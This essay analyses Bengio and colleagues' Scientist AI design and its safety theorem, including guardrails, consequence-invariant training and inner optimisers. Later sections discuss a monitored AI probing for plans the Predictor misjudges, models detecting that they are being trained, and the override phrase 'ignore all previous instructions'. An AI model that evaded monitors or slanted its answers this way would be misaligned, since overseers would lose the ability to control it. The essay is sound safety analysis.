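In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* contrasts a weighing scale, which can only display a number, with a language model that can send emails and run code. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is a system's ability to learn and to reason from what it has learned.

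Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and no goal-directedness. They restrict both in case one restriction fails. The trained core, the Predictor, can only return a probability. For a given prior and dataset, only one probability is correct, so an ideal Predictor could not choose an answer for the effects it would have.

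A probability can still have large effects if people act on it. If the town's engineers shut down a power line whenever the Predictor estimates the chance of a fault at above 20%, its estimates determine when the line is shut down. The design's safety therefore depends mostly on the Predictor having no goals.

By this definition, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals either. But it may imitate the goals of the people who wrote the text, so Bengio's group starts by changing the training data.

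### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a contractor writes in an inspection report, "The backup line is sound." A language model would train on that sentence as it stands. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose first turning it into a record of who wrote what, where and when, a step they call contextualisation. This record, which they call a communication act, is true even if the line is faulty.

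| Source | Record in the training data | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | "Contractor A wrote in a report in March: 'The backup line is sound'" | Communication act |
| Greeting in an email | "Engineer B wrote 'Hello!' to Contractor A" | Communication act |
| Voltmeter | "The meter on the backup line read 212 volts at 14:05" | Factual observation |
| Program that adds up meter readings | "The program returned 41.7 MWh" | Factual observation |

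Proven mathematical statements also count as factual. Scientific theories usually enter as communication acts, so the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus.

The claim "The backup line is sound" becomes a latent statement, a statement about the world whose truth the data do not record. A second trained model, the Explainer, generates other latent statements that might explain the report, such as "Contractor A tested the line". The Predictor then assigns probabilities to all these statements.

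In the earlier example, a voltage dip had put the probability of a fault at 31%. Suppose Contractor A tests only one line in ten, reports those results accurately, and calls every other line sound without looking. The probability that A's report says "sound" is then

0.69 + 0.31 × 0.9 ≈ 97%.

A language model that had learned A's habits would be right to continue the report with "sound" 97% of the time. But since A would write this about most faulty lines too, the report is weak evidence:

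P(fault | report) = (0.31 × 0.9) / 0.97 ≈ 29%.

So the probability that the line really is sound is only 71%.

The Predictor can estimate this directly, in a single pass through its network, or use the Explainer's statements. With the statements, it would give "Contractor A tested the line" a probability of 7%, and put the chance of a fault at zero if A tested it and 31% if not. The weighted average is again 29%. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct estimate to intuition and the use of statements to deliberate reasoning. Users can also read the statements as an explanation. Separate code, called the scaffold, then releases or withholds the answer according to a rule about predicted harm.

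Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer, which they call the generator, can be held to a lower safety standard than the Predictor, because the Predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer proposes. This would be right if the Predictor's probabilities were exact, since the weighted average would then be 29% whichever statements the Explainer chose. When the probabilities are approximate, the answer depends on which statements it chooses. An Explainer that had learned to favour one answer could select statements on which the Predictor errs in that direction, much as the planners in the Wall experiments found errors in their world models.

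### Why explaining should work better than imitating

If most of the data are communication acts, a network might do well by learning who tends to write what. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, whenever someone asserts a claim, the Explainer include its truth among the latent statements. They expect training to favour these statements because one fact can explain many records. A faulty backup line would explain the voltage dips, an engineer's complaint, a translation of that complaint, and the hospital's order for a generator. A model of people's writing habits would need to account for each of these separately, and the prior they have in mind favours shorter explanations.

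Facts, unlike claims, also have to be consistent with one another. If one contractor calls the line sound and another calls it faulty, both records of what they said are true, but the line can't be both sound and faulty. The probability that the Predictor assigns to a fault therefore affects its predictions about everything connected to the line.

This argument is weakest where people share a mistake. If every contractor relies on the same outdated wiring diagram, "the line is sound" and "contractors believe the line is sound" explain their reports equally well, and only a measurement can tell them apart. For many questions about history or people's motives, no such measurement exists. Bengio and colleagues say they are assuming that the best explanations will usually centre on facts.

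Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model would learn to repeat the claims, but the Predictor would learn about the people making them. To do this, the Predictor must infer that the claims are not independent evidence, just as a thousand copies of Contractor A's report provide no more evidence about the line than one copy.

Contextualisation leaves the Predictor able to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could recover a language model's predictions from a good Predictor by asking how likely a text is to continue with each possible word. They take this as a reason to think the design need not be less capable. But it also means that the Predictor can reproduce human drives for anyone who asks what a person would write. Fornasiere and colleagues would let public users ask only questions of fact, not questions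 about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

### What training may reward

Even a predictor that never imitates anyone could learn to influence the world, because causing an event is one way to predict it correctly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil player who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that the Predictor is never rewarded for influencing the events it predicts.

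Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for the real or expected effects of its answers. That excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) based on what happens in the world, as well as some ordinary engineering. Suppose the town's engineers save five versions of the Predictor, called checkpoints, during training, use each for a month, and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts. That version may have forecast shortages that came true only because residents reacted to the forecast. By keeping it, the engineers would reward it for causing shortages. Under the rule, they have to compare checkpoints using only the fixed training data.

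A supplier who replaced one Predictor with another because customers preferred the new one's answers would also be selecting for consequences. Companies may find this part of the rule hard to follow.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Engineers can also record what happened after an answer and add the record to a later Predictor's training data, as long as they treat it as evidence to explain and not as a score. One way to keep the record from acting as a score is to split the training objective in two. The first part fits the Predictor's explanations to the fixed dataset. The second trains its forecasts to follow from those explanations, without letting forecast errors change the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet checked whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

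The definition is based on symmetry. Let σ be any way of swapping future outcomes that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q with the same swap applied to its questions. The training objective J must then satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ).

If J rewarded Q for bringing about one of two equally likely outcomes, swapping those outcomes would change the score, and J would fail the test. Training updates to the predictor must have the same symmetry.

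Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a rise equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 while remaining accurate, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. But swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image situations. At 0 it must forecast 1/2, so it cannot push the number towards 5.

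It could still steer the number towards 0 from both sides, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They require only the training process to be symmetrical, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors by chance. The 2025 paper claimed that the design "eliminates goal-directedness", but the 2026 safety theorem only bounds the probability that such errors add up to something dangerous.

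### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the town publishes a forecast of the chance of a power shortage each evening. Residents might respond to a high forecast by rushing to charge their cars, which would make a shortage more likely, or by using less electricity.

| How residents react to a forecast of 50% or more | Chance of a shortage if the forecast is below 50% | Chance if it is 50% or more | Forecasts that would be correct |
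|---|---|---|---|
| Most rush to charge their cars | 10% | 95% | 10% and 95% |
| Some rush to charge their cars | 10% | 60% | 10% and 60% |
| Most use less electricity | 80% | 10% | None |

In the first row, both 10% and 95% are correct if published. Their expected squared errors are

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048,

so a predictor rewarded for its accuracy after publication would do better by forecasting 95% and causing the shortage.

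In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect the rest of the world. The AI then has nothing to gain by influencing the outcome, but its answer may become wrong once people read it. In the third row, if residents without a forecast behave as they do after a low one, the answer is 80%. Publishing that figure would cut the real chance to 10%.

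The 2026 design asks a separate question for each possible forecast q: if q were published, how likely would a shortage be? A forecast is consistent if the Predictor's answer is q itself,

q = Q(shortage | do(forecast = q)),

where "do" means setting the forecast to q regardless of what the Predictor would otherwise have returned. The scaffold then chooses among the consistent forecasts, using explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which in the first two rows is 10%.

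Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest making this choice without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the scaffold would publish 60% in the second row, making a shortage six times as likely as it had to be. The 2026 rule is better for the hospital. Under that rule the scaffold does choose a forecast for its effects, but people can at least read the code that makes the choice.

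When no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest error. In the third row, that forecast is just under 50%, and the real chance would then be 80%. The engineers would be better off with both conditional answers than with that single number.

This depends on the Predictor answering the hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The town publishes one forecast each evening, so its records never show what would have happened after a different forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

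### Can anyone build it?

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The Predictor would therefore train on few confirmed examples of the factual statements that users ask about, and might handle them badly. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor also learns from the latent statements. Whenever someone makes a claim, it has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps explain the data.

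This practice could still teach the Predictor a subtly wrong meaning. "The line is sound" might come to mean "a competent inspector would call the line sound", which would explain nearly all the same records. Bengio and colleagues expect varied data to penalise this drift, but they say this needs testing. They suggest checking whether the Predictor distinguishes a fact from a report of it, gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and avoids giving high probabilities to contradictory statements.

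Contextualisation is less developed. The 2026 paper lists what the process must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. When in doubt, the process should record a statement as a communication act rather than a fact. This is sensible because wrongly recording a statement as a fact is much worse than the opposite mistake. Bayesian updating gives every recorded fact a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. If the process mistakenly recorded "The backup line is sound" as a fact, the ideal posterior would rule out a fault however many voltage dips followed. Bengio and colleagues expect some errors of this kind, and propose data-quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer when safety is at stake.

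Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Until then, they would leave a margin for error. If the Predictor's answers are within two percentage points of the posterior, for example, engineers who need the probability of a fault to be below 5% should accept only answers below 3%. But someone first has to establish that two-point bound, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the error to future work. Even a well-trained Predictor may be confidently wrong about rare kinds of question, which could include the questions about disasters that matter most.

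### Agents, experiments and time

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that a good predictor could still lead to an agent. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might output a plan that includes building an agent. The Predictor would not produce such a plan by itself, because it only returns probabilities. But a scaffold could generate many plans and pick the one that the Predictor rates most likely to work. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2025 that a user could also repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then carry out the answers. They proposed using another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger. The 2026 argument covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agents built around it to future work.

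The Predictor might also develop a goal without anyone rewarding it. Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long scheme harder to carry out. They also expect the Explainer's statements to include any goal that the network can express in words. But they acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that never appear in those statements, and that getting an AI to reveal everything it knows is an unsolved problem.

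The post's other main objection is that a system can't learn causes without acting. For example, faults and voltage dips might occur together because faults cause dips, because dips damage the line, or because hot weather causes both. One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on what people have written would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

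The objection is overstated, because the training data can include past experiments. If an engineer disconnected the line and recorded what happened, the Predictor can learn from that action without taking it. New questions may still need new experiments, which Fornasiere and colleagues say the Scientist AI would have no drive to run. If two theories fit the data equally well, it would average over both. People, or a scaffold following explicit rules, would have to decide which experiment to run, though the Predictor could help by estimating what each one would reveal.

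This could be slow. The post predicts that Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. If so, the Scientist AI might arrive only after others had built the agents it was meant to replace. Bengio and colleagues planned for this in 2025 by proposing a quicker version, in which developers fine-tune an existing language model to suggest how a user's request could lead to harm. The post welcomes that idea, despite its other criticisms. But this version would offer weaker assurances, because it would start from a model that had learned by imitation.

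The full design would start from a randomly initialised network. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could match a language model's predictive ability with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. If they are right, training a Scientist AI to rival the leading language models would cost about as much as training one of those models, plus the cost of contextualising the data.

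The one experiment listed on LawZero's research page tests existing language models, not the Scientist AI. Researchers took Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and disturbed their internal activity while they processed a particular sentence, either by masking some of the activity, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence was affected, the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell dropout from noise. Since developers sometimes use dropout only during training, a model might recognise from it that it is being trained. That would be a reason to distrust good behaviour during training, but the experiment is not evidence that the Scientist AI would do better.

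For a more direct test, developers could fine-tune an existing language model, rather than train one from scratch, on contextualised data with the Scientist AI's objective, and compare it with a copy that had ordinary fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues say that such experiments could provide evidence for the design's advantages in safety and accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues report that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

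## What has been proved about the Scientist AI?

For now, the case for the Scientist AI's safety rests mainly on a formal argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the argument, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions. The central proof is only a few lines long, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on whether those conditions hold.

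Two of the smaller results in the 2026 paper concern the exact posterior, which is the target of training. The posterior passes the symmetry test for consequence-invariance because it depends only on the prior and the recorded data, and swapping future outcomes changes neither. Bengio and colleagues also show that if a Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, the Predictor will very rarely be confident when the posterior is not. This proof is easy because it assumes convergence, which is hard to prove.

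The main result, Theorem 5.26, gives an upper bound on the probability that a Predictor is dangerous if training stops at any step before the Predictor converges.

### When the scaffold releases an answer

The theorem assumes that the Predictor operates behind the probabilistic guardrail, the rule that tells the scaffold when to withhold an answer. Designers first name a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer, and how likely H is if it returns nothing. It compares the two on the log-odds scale,

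logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where Q is the Predictor and α is a threshold that the designers choose. A rise of α multiplies the odds of H by e^α. A threshold of 0.01 therefore lets a single answer raise the odds by about 1%.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and the scaffold withholds it. The example leaves out the chance of harm if the figure is withheld, which the rule also needs. If that chance is 0.1%, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of harm by about 6, and any sensible threshold would block it. But if the user is likely to go ahead anyway, and the chance of harm without the figure is 29.9%,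 the rise is only about 0.005, and a threshold of 0.01 would allow the release.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In the town, withholding a storm forecast could leave the hospital without a reserve. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that situations where withholding carries its own risks need a separate analysis.

### What makes a Predictor dangerous

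Because the guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm, a Predictor that underestimates harm will approve answers it should block. To capture this failure, Bengio and colleagues compare an entire guarded deployment with a policy of never answering, and they use the posterior Pₙ as the judge instead of the Predictor:

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | guarded Q answers) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers),

or zero if the difference is negative. They call a(Q) the residual risk, and Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than a limit, A_safe. The designers set A_safe for the deployment as a whole, and α for each answer.

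A_safe limits how much the system adds to the risk, whatever the risk was before. An A_safe of 0.1 would allow a rise from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million, but also a rise from 10% to 10.9%.

A Predictor can be dangerous under this definition without having any goals, so the theorem covers more than scheming. For example, a Predictor counts as dangerous if it has failed to learn that ice brings down power lines and this raises the town's risk of a blackout enough.

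### The proof

The Predictor is trained to reduce a loss J, which measures how far it is from the posterior and equals zero only when the two agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of J into bands of equal width, so Predictors in the same band have roughly the same total error.

Before training, a network's weights are random, and some fraction of the random Predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may make dangerous Predictors more or less common within a band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous fraction can become in any band at any step.

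Let D mean "the Predictor is dangerous", and write Pr₀ for probabilities before training and Prₜ for probabilities after t steps. Adding up over the bands B,

Prₜ(D) = Σ Prₜ(D | B) Prₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad Pr₀(D | B) Prₜ(B)

≤ C_bad R_shell Σ Prₜ(B)

= C_bad R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad, the third uses the definition of R_shell, and the last holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

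Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Share of trained Predictors in the band | Dangerous after training, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 5% | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 15% | 8 |
| Low | 2 | 80% | 10 |

R_shell is 4 in a million, from the middle band. C_bad is 5, because the fraction in the low band grew from 2 to 10. The theorem therefore gives a limit of 20 in a million, while the true figure is 9.3. The limit is loose because it combines the worst starting fraction with the worst growth, which come from different bands. An appendix to the paper gives a tighter version that treats each band separately.

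The bands are necessary because training moves Predictors from high loss to low loss. If dangerous Predictors were rare overall but common among the accurate ones, an average over all random networks would hide the problem.

A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment should become about as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result applies only at the end of an idealised training run, and real developers will stop well before that.

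### Why a finite C_bad is not enough

A finite C_bad exists if there are finitely many bands and training can't produce kinds of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. A fraction can't exceed 1, so C_bad never has to be larger than 1 divided by the smallest nonzero starting fraction.

The usefulness of the bound therefore depends only on the size of C_bad. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 10³, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹, which would be an excellent result. If C_bad is instead 10¹², the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

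The proof also doesn't use contextualised data or consequence-invariant training, so one could write the same inequality for a chatbot trained on human approval. The Scientist AI is supposed to differ in having a small R_shell and C_bad, but the argument for this is separate and mostly informal.

Nobody can yet calculate either number. Sampling random networks would be a poor way to estimate R_shell, because networks with random weights are so rarely accurate that nobody would find one by chance in the low-loss bands, where developers hope training will end. The theorem's starting fraction for those bands is well defined, but nobody will be able to observe the networks it describes.

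### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where H is severe harm to a group of initially healthy users. To cause H, the chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long series of conversations, and the Predictor would have to misjudge the risk repeatedly.

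They suppose that there are 100 users with 100 safety-critical replies each, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of Predictors that made all of them would be

(10⁻²)^(100 × 100) = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. That assumption would be unrealistic, because a network uses the same weights to answer every question, so one gap in what it has learned can cause thousands of mistakes. Suppose one Predictor in a million has failed to learn that constant flattery can isolate a vulnerable person. It might misjudge nearly all 10,000 replies, so the fraction of dangerous Predictors would be about one in a million, however many replies the harm required.

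The appendix takes a geometric approach instead. We can picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are 10,000 questions, 100 of which bear on H, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 will on average account for 1% of its squared length. The appendix's formula gives a chance below 10⁻³¹³ that they account for 10% or more.

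The calculation also assumes that errors point in random directions, and real errors may not. Bengio and colleagues recognise that harmful errors could stop being rare if they lie along directions that the loss hardly penalises. In the general version of the argument, they assume, without deriving it, that dangerous patterns are exponentially rare within a band.

They require questions about H to receive a minimum share of the weight in training, to try to ensure that harmful errors noticeably raise the loss. Suppose the total loss is 0.001. If questions about H carry 0.1% of the weight, their average loss could be as high as 1, but if they carry 10%, it can be at most 0.01. This precaution is sensible and easy to take, though a low average still allows a bad mistake on a single question.

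A single mistake is enough to cause some harms. One wrongly released answer to the toxin question, for example, might be all that the user needs. With the illustrative figure of 1% for each mistake, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Similarly, one bad forecast on a stormy evening could lead to a blackout at the hospital. The theorem is still valid for these events, but the argument that its bound is small no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues restrict that argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large.

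### Could training favour dangerous Predictors anyway?

Consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for making H happen. Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous Predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search will reliably find only if something signals that it is getting closer. They argue that their training provides no such signal, so C_bad should be small.

Training could still favour dangerous patterns by accident. The algorithm that adjusts the weights responds to features such as the size and direction of the gradients (how the loss changes as each weight changes). If these are correlated with dangerous errors, training will make such errors more common even though no one rewarded them. For example, training would tend to find the simplest rule that fits the town's weather records, and that rule might work well on ordinary days but underestimate the damage from every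 ice storm.

Bengio and colleagues accept that some of this will happen. They expect the logarithm of the increase to be roughly proportional to the number of coordinated errors that H requires. With 100 errors, the probability could rise by a factor of something like e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In the geometric example, that would still leave a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷⁰. So C_bad can be enormous, as long as R_shell is small enough to keep their product tiny. But the argument then depends heavily on the extreme rarity in the geometric example. If a shared blind spot made the real R_shell one in a million, an increase of even a few thousand times would be alarming.

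A related worry is that an inner optimiser might form. This is a search process with its own objective, which develops inside a network because it helps with the task the developers set. It might answer most questions honestly but slant its answers about H.

Bengio and colleagues reply that, to be dangerous, an inner optimiser would have to either reveal its goals in the statements that the Explainer produces, where people might notice them, or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors about harm. The theorem already counts any Predictor that sustains such a pattern, whatever the cause.

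The reply is correct but incomplete, because it depends on the same two unknown numbers. An inner optimiser is also especially difficult for the rarity argument, since a single mechanism would cause all the errors. To predict people well, a network must be able to represent their plans, and a random network with equally low loss would need that ability too. C_bad depends on whether training turns this ability into a search that serves the network's own goals more often than low loss alone would lead us to expect, which nobody has measured.

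### Beliefs the network does not report

Suppose someone tampers with the hospital's meter so that it shows normal power during a blackout. A network might represent the tampering internally, because doing so helps explain other records, but still assign a high probability to the hospital having power. If the training data contain only meter readings, a network that predicts what the meter will show can score as well as one that predicts whether the hospital actually has power.

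In 2021, Paul Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model's answers to reflect what it has worked out. This matters here because Bengio's group wants to achieve safety through honesty. If the network's answers can leave out a belief about harm, the guardrail will not act on that belief.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial solution. The Predictor uses the same language for observed and unobserved facts, so people can ask it directly whether the hospital has power, as well as what the meter shows. The Explainer's statements must also contribute to the prediction. If it offers "the meter is working" as an explanation, the Predictor must give that statement a probability consistent with the probabilities of everything else. Training penalises explanations that sound plausible but do not support the conclusion.

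This works only for beliefs that the network can put into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that the theorem does not require a full solution to this problem, because a hidden belief can cause harm only by affecting answers, and a dangerous Predictor is defined by its answers. That is a good reason to use this definition, but it also means that people can't easily use the network's explanations to check whether C_bad is small, since the explanations are least informative about the beliefs that would be most worrying.

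### Many small risks

The guardrail limits each answer, whereas people care about the total. Suppose the chance of H is one in a million if the system never answers, and α is 0.02. The scaffold then releases 1,000 answers, each of which adds 0.01 to the log-odds. Every answer passes the test. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and the odds become

10⁻⁶ × e¹⁰ ≈ 0.022,

which is a probability of about 2%. The risk has grown more than 20,000 times without the guardrail blocking anything.

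The total would still be 2% even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. Giving the guardrail all the earlier answers would not solve the problem either, because at each step it would still compare releasing the next answer with withholding it.

Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the posterior's own guarded deployment stays within A_safe. They state that this does not follow from the rule for single answers, and that someone must check or assume it for each deployment. Without this assumption, the posterior would count as dangerous, and better training would bring the Predictor closer to a dangerous target.

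One remedy is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the answers. If A_safe is 0.1 and there are 1,000 answers, each could add at most 0.0001 to the risk. With a million answers, the limit would be one ten-millionth, and the Predictor's errors would probably be much larger. Another remedy is a running budget, from which the scaffold subtracts the estimated risk of each answer until nothing is left. Most answers carry no appreciable risk, so a budget would last longer than an equal division suggests. But somebody would have to decide what happens when it runs out, and Bengio and colleagues leave budgets that reset or change over time to future work.

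The theorem also covers only one Predictor. If several companies each ran one, or if Predictors answered questions about one another's forecasts, the risks could combine in ways that nobody has analysed.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero acknowledges most of the theorem's limits. It says the argument addresses the risk of the Predictor developing hidden goals, but does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

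Misuse includes asking questions designed to mislead the guardrail. The Scientist AI may be harder to manipulate than a chatbot, because it treats "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of what someone wrote, not as an order. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give it partial protection and leave the analysis to future work. An attacker could still search for a question on which the Predictor underestimates harm.

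LawZero also calls the Scientist AI an "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems and blocking their harmful actions. This may turn out to be its most valuable use, but the theorem does little to support it. The monitored system would choose which actions to submit, and if it tried many variations of a harmful plan, it might find one that the Predictor misjudged.

The theorem also does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal, which is easy to overlook because it defines danger by the posterior. Suppose the hospital's main line and its backup run through the same tunnel, and no record mentions this. The posterior will treat the two lines as more independent than they are. A Predictor that matches the posterior will do the same, and it will not count as dangerous under the theorem, even though one flood could cut both lines. More data might reveal the tunnel, but a better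 training process could not. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the possibility that someone chooses the data or the prior so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is a reasonable summary of the argument about hidden goals, because a Predictor closer to the posterior has less room for coordinated deception. But the conclusion doesn't extend to misuse, because a more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone trying to make the toxin, and the guardrail would have to block more answers to compensate.

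### How to test it

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could show that their assumptions are wrong. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting weights and record their losses. Red teams or an automated search would then look for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training tends to end. If they found many in one band, R_shell could not be small enough for their argument to hold.

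Finding dangerous Predictors after training would not show whether they had been common from the start or training had multiplied them. The distinction would hardly matter for safety, because the bound depends on the product of how common they were initially and how much training multiplied them. To investigate the growth (C_bad) separately, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with the same loss and checking whether gradients and other features visible to the training algorithm predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, C_bad could be large.

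Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. Researchers would have to train about three billion randomly sampled Predictors, and find none dangerous, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a billion is dangerous. A targeted search needs fewer, but it might find nothing only because the search was poor. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute a claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it. They would look to structural arguments to certify it, or to methods from statistical physics that estimate how many configurations of a system have a given energy.

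A dangerous Predictor is also hard to recognise, because the definition depends on a posterior that nobody can calculate for the real world. Researchers could start with artificial worlds small enough to calculate it exactly, such as the number that moves up or down in response to forecasts. They could then count how often ordinary training produces coordinated errors about a chosen H, and whether that happens more often when training rewards the effects of the answers. If rewarding those effects made no difference even in a small world, the main reason for expecting a low C_bad would be in doubt.

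## Who decides what counts as harm, and how is it written down?

The theorem about dangerous Predictors applies to one harmful event at a time, and people have to choose that event. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that humans should make. The other two designs depend on the same kind of decision. An objective-driven agent has no guardrail until someone writes a cost function for that guardrail, and a verifier can't check a battery schedule until someone states what the schedule must achieve.

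"The hospital must not lose power" is about as clear as such a decision gets, but it means something different in each design.

### One rule in three languages

For an objective-driven agent, the rule becomes a number attached to each predicted state s:

cost(s) = 1,000 if supply(s) < demand(s), and 0 otherwise.

Supply and demand here are the hospital's, and the agent has to recover both from a learned representation.

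For guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest languages such as PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic. Temporal logic adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and PCTL adds limits on probability. The rule could be

P≥0.9999 [ G≤24 (supply ≥ demand) ],

which means that, with a probability of at least 0.9999, supply meets demand at every hourly step for the next 24 hours.

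The designers of a Scientist AI would write the harmful event H as an ordinary sentence, such as "The hospital loses power at some point in the next 24 hours."

| Question | Cost | Formula | Event H |
|---|---|---|---|
| For how long? | Until the agent's plan ends; the critic has to estimate the rest | 24 hourly steps, ignoring anything between them | 24 hours, but the sentence doesn't settle whether a flicker counts |
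| At what probability? | None given; the weight of 1,000 trades risk against money | At least 0.9999 | None in H; separate thresholds limit the added risk |
| At whose expense? | Anyone whose losses have no cost term | Anyone the formula leaves out | Anyone H leaves out |

Like a probability limit, the weight in the cost function affects how much risk of harm the agent will accept. The agent's other costs are in pounds, so a weight of 1,000 makes it treat an hour without power at the hospital as a loss of £1,000. If it averages over possible futures, it will accept a 10% chance of such an hour for any gain above £100. A designer might pick 1,000 because it looks large, without noticing that it sets a price on an hour without power.

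The probability in the formula covers only one day. Over a year of daily schedules, independent risks could add up to a 3.6% chance of a blackout. The formula also treats a one-hour blackout and a ten-hour blackout as the same violation. Engineers with a minute-by-minute model might prefer to allow interruptions that each end within a minute. They would also have to limit the total time without power, because a supply that failed every other minute, all day, would satisfy the first rule.

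H leaves more to interpretation. The hospital's lights might go out for five seconds while its generator starts, and people could disagree about whether that counts. Bengio and colleagues want the posterior to cover several readings of H, so that the guardrail errs on the side of caution. Even an unlikely reading can then be enough to block an answer. Suppose the Predictor gives only a 1% probability to the strict reading, in which any interruption counts, and a schedule raises the chance of an interruption from 0.1% to 2% but leaves the chance of a longer blackout at 0.01%. The probability of H then rises from about 0.011% to 0.030%. The log-odds increase by 1.0, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would withhold the schedule.

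Moral terms are harder to use in H. If the town wanted H to include "an unfair share of the power cuts", the Predictor could forecast how many residents would call a schedule unfair, but that forecast wouldn't settle whether they were right. Bengio's group says that its argument for accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value, and that the Scientist AI is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth. The town would have to replace "unfair" with a factual condition, such as one street losing power for more than twice the average time.

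The thresholds are value judgements too. If designers lower A_safe, the limit on how much risk a whole deployment may add, more Predictors count as dangerous and the theorem's bound may get worse. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off and leave the choice to the designers.

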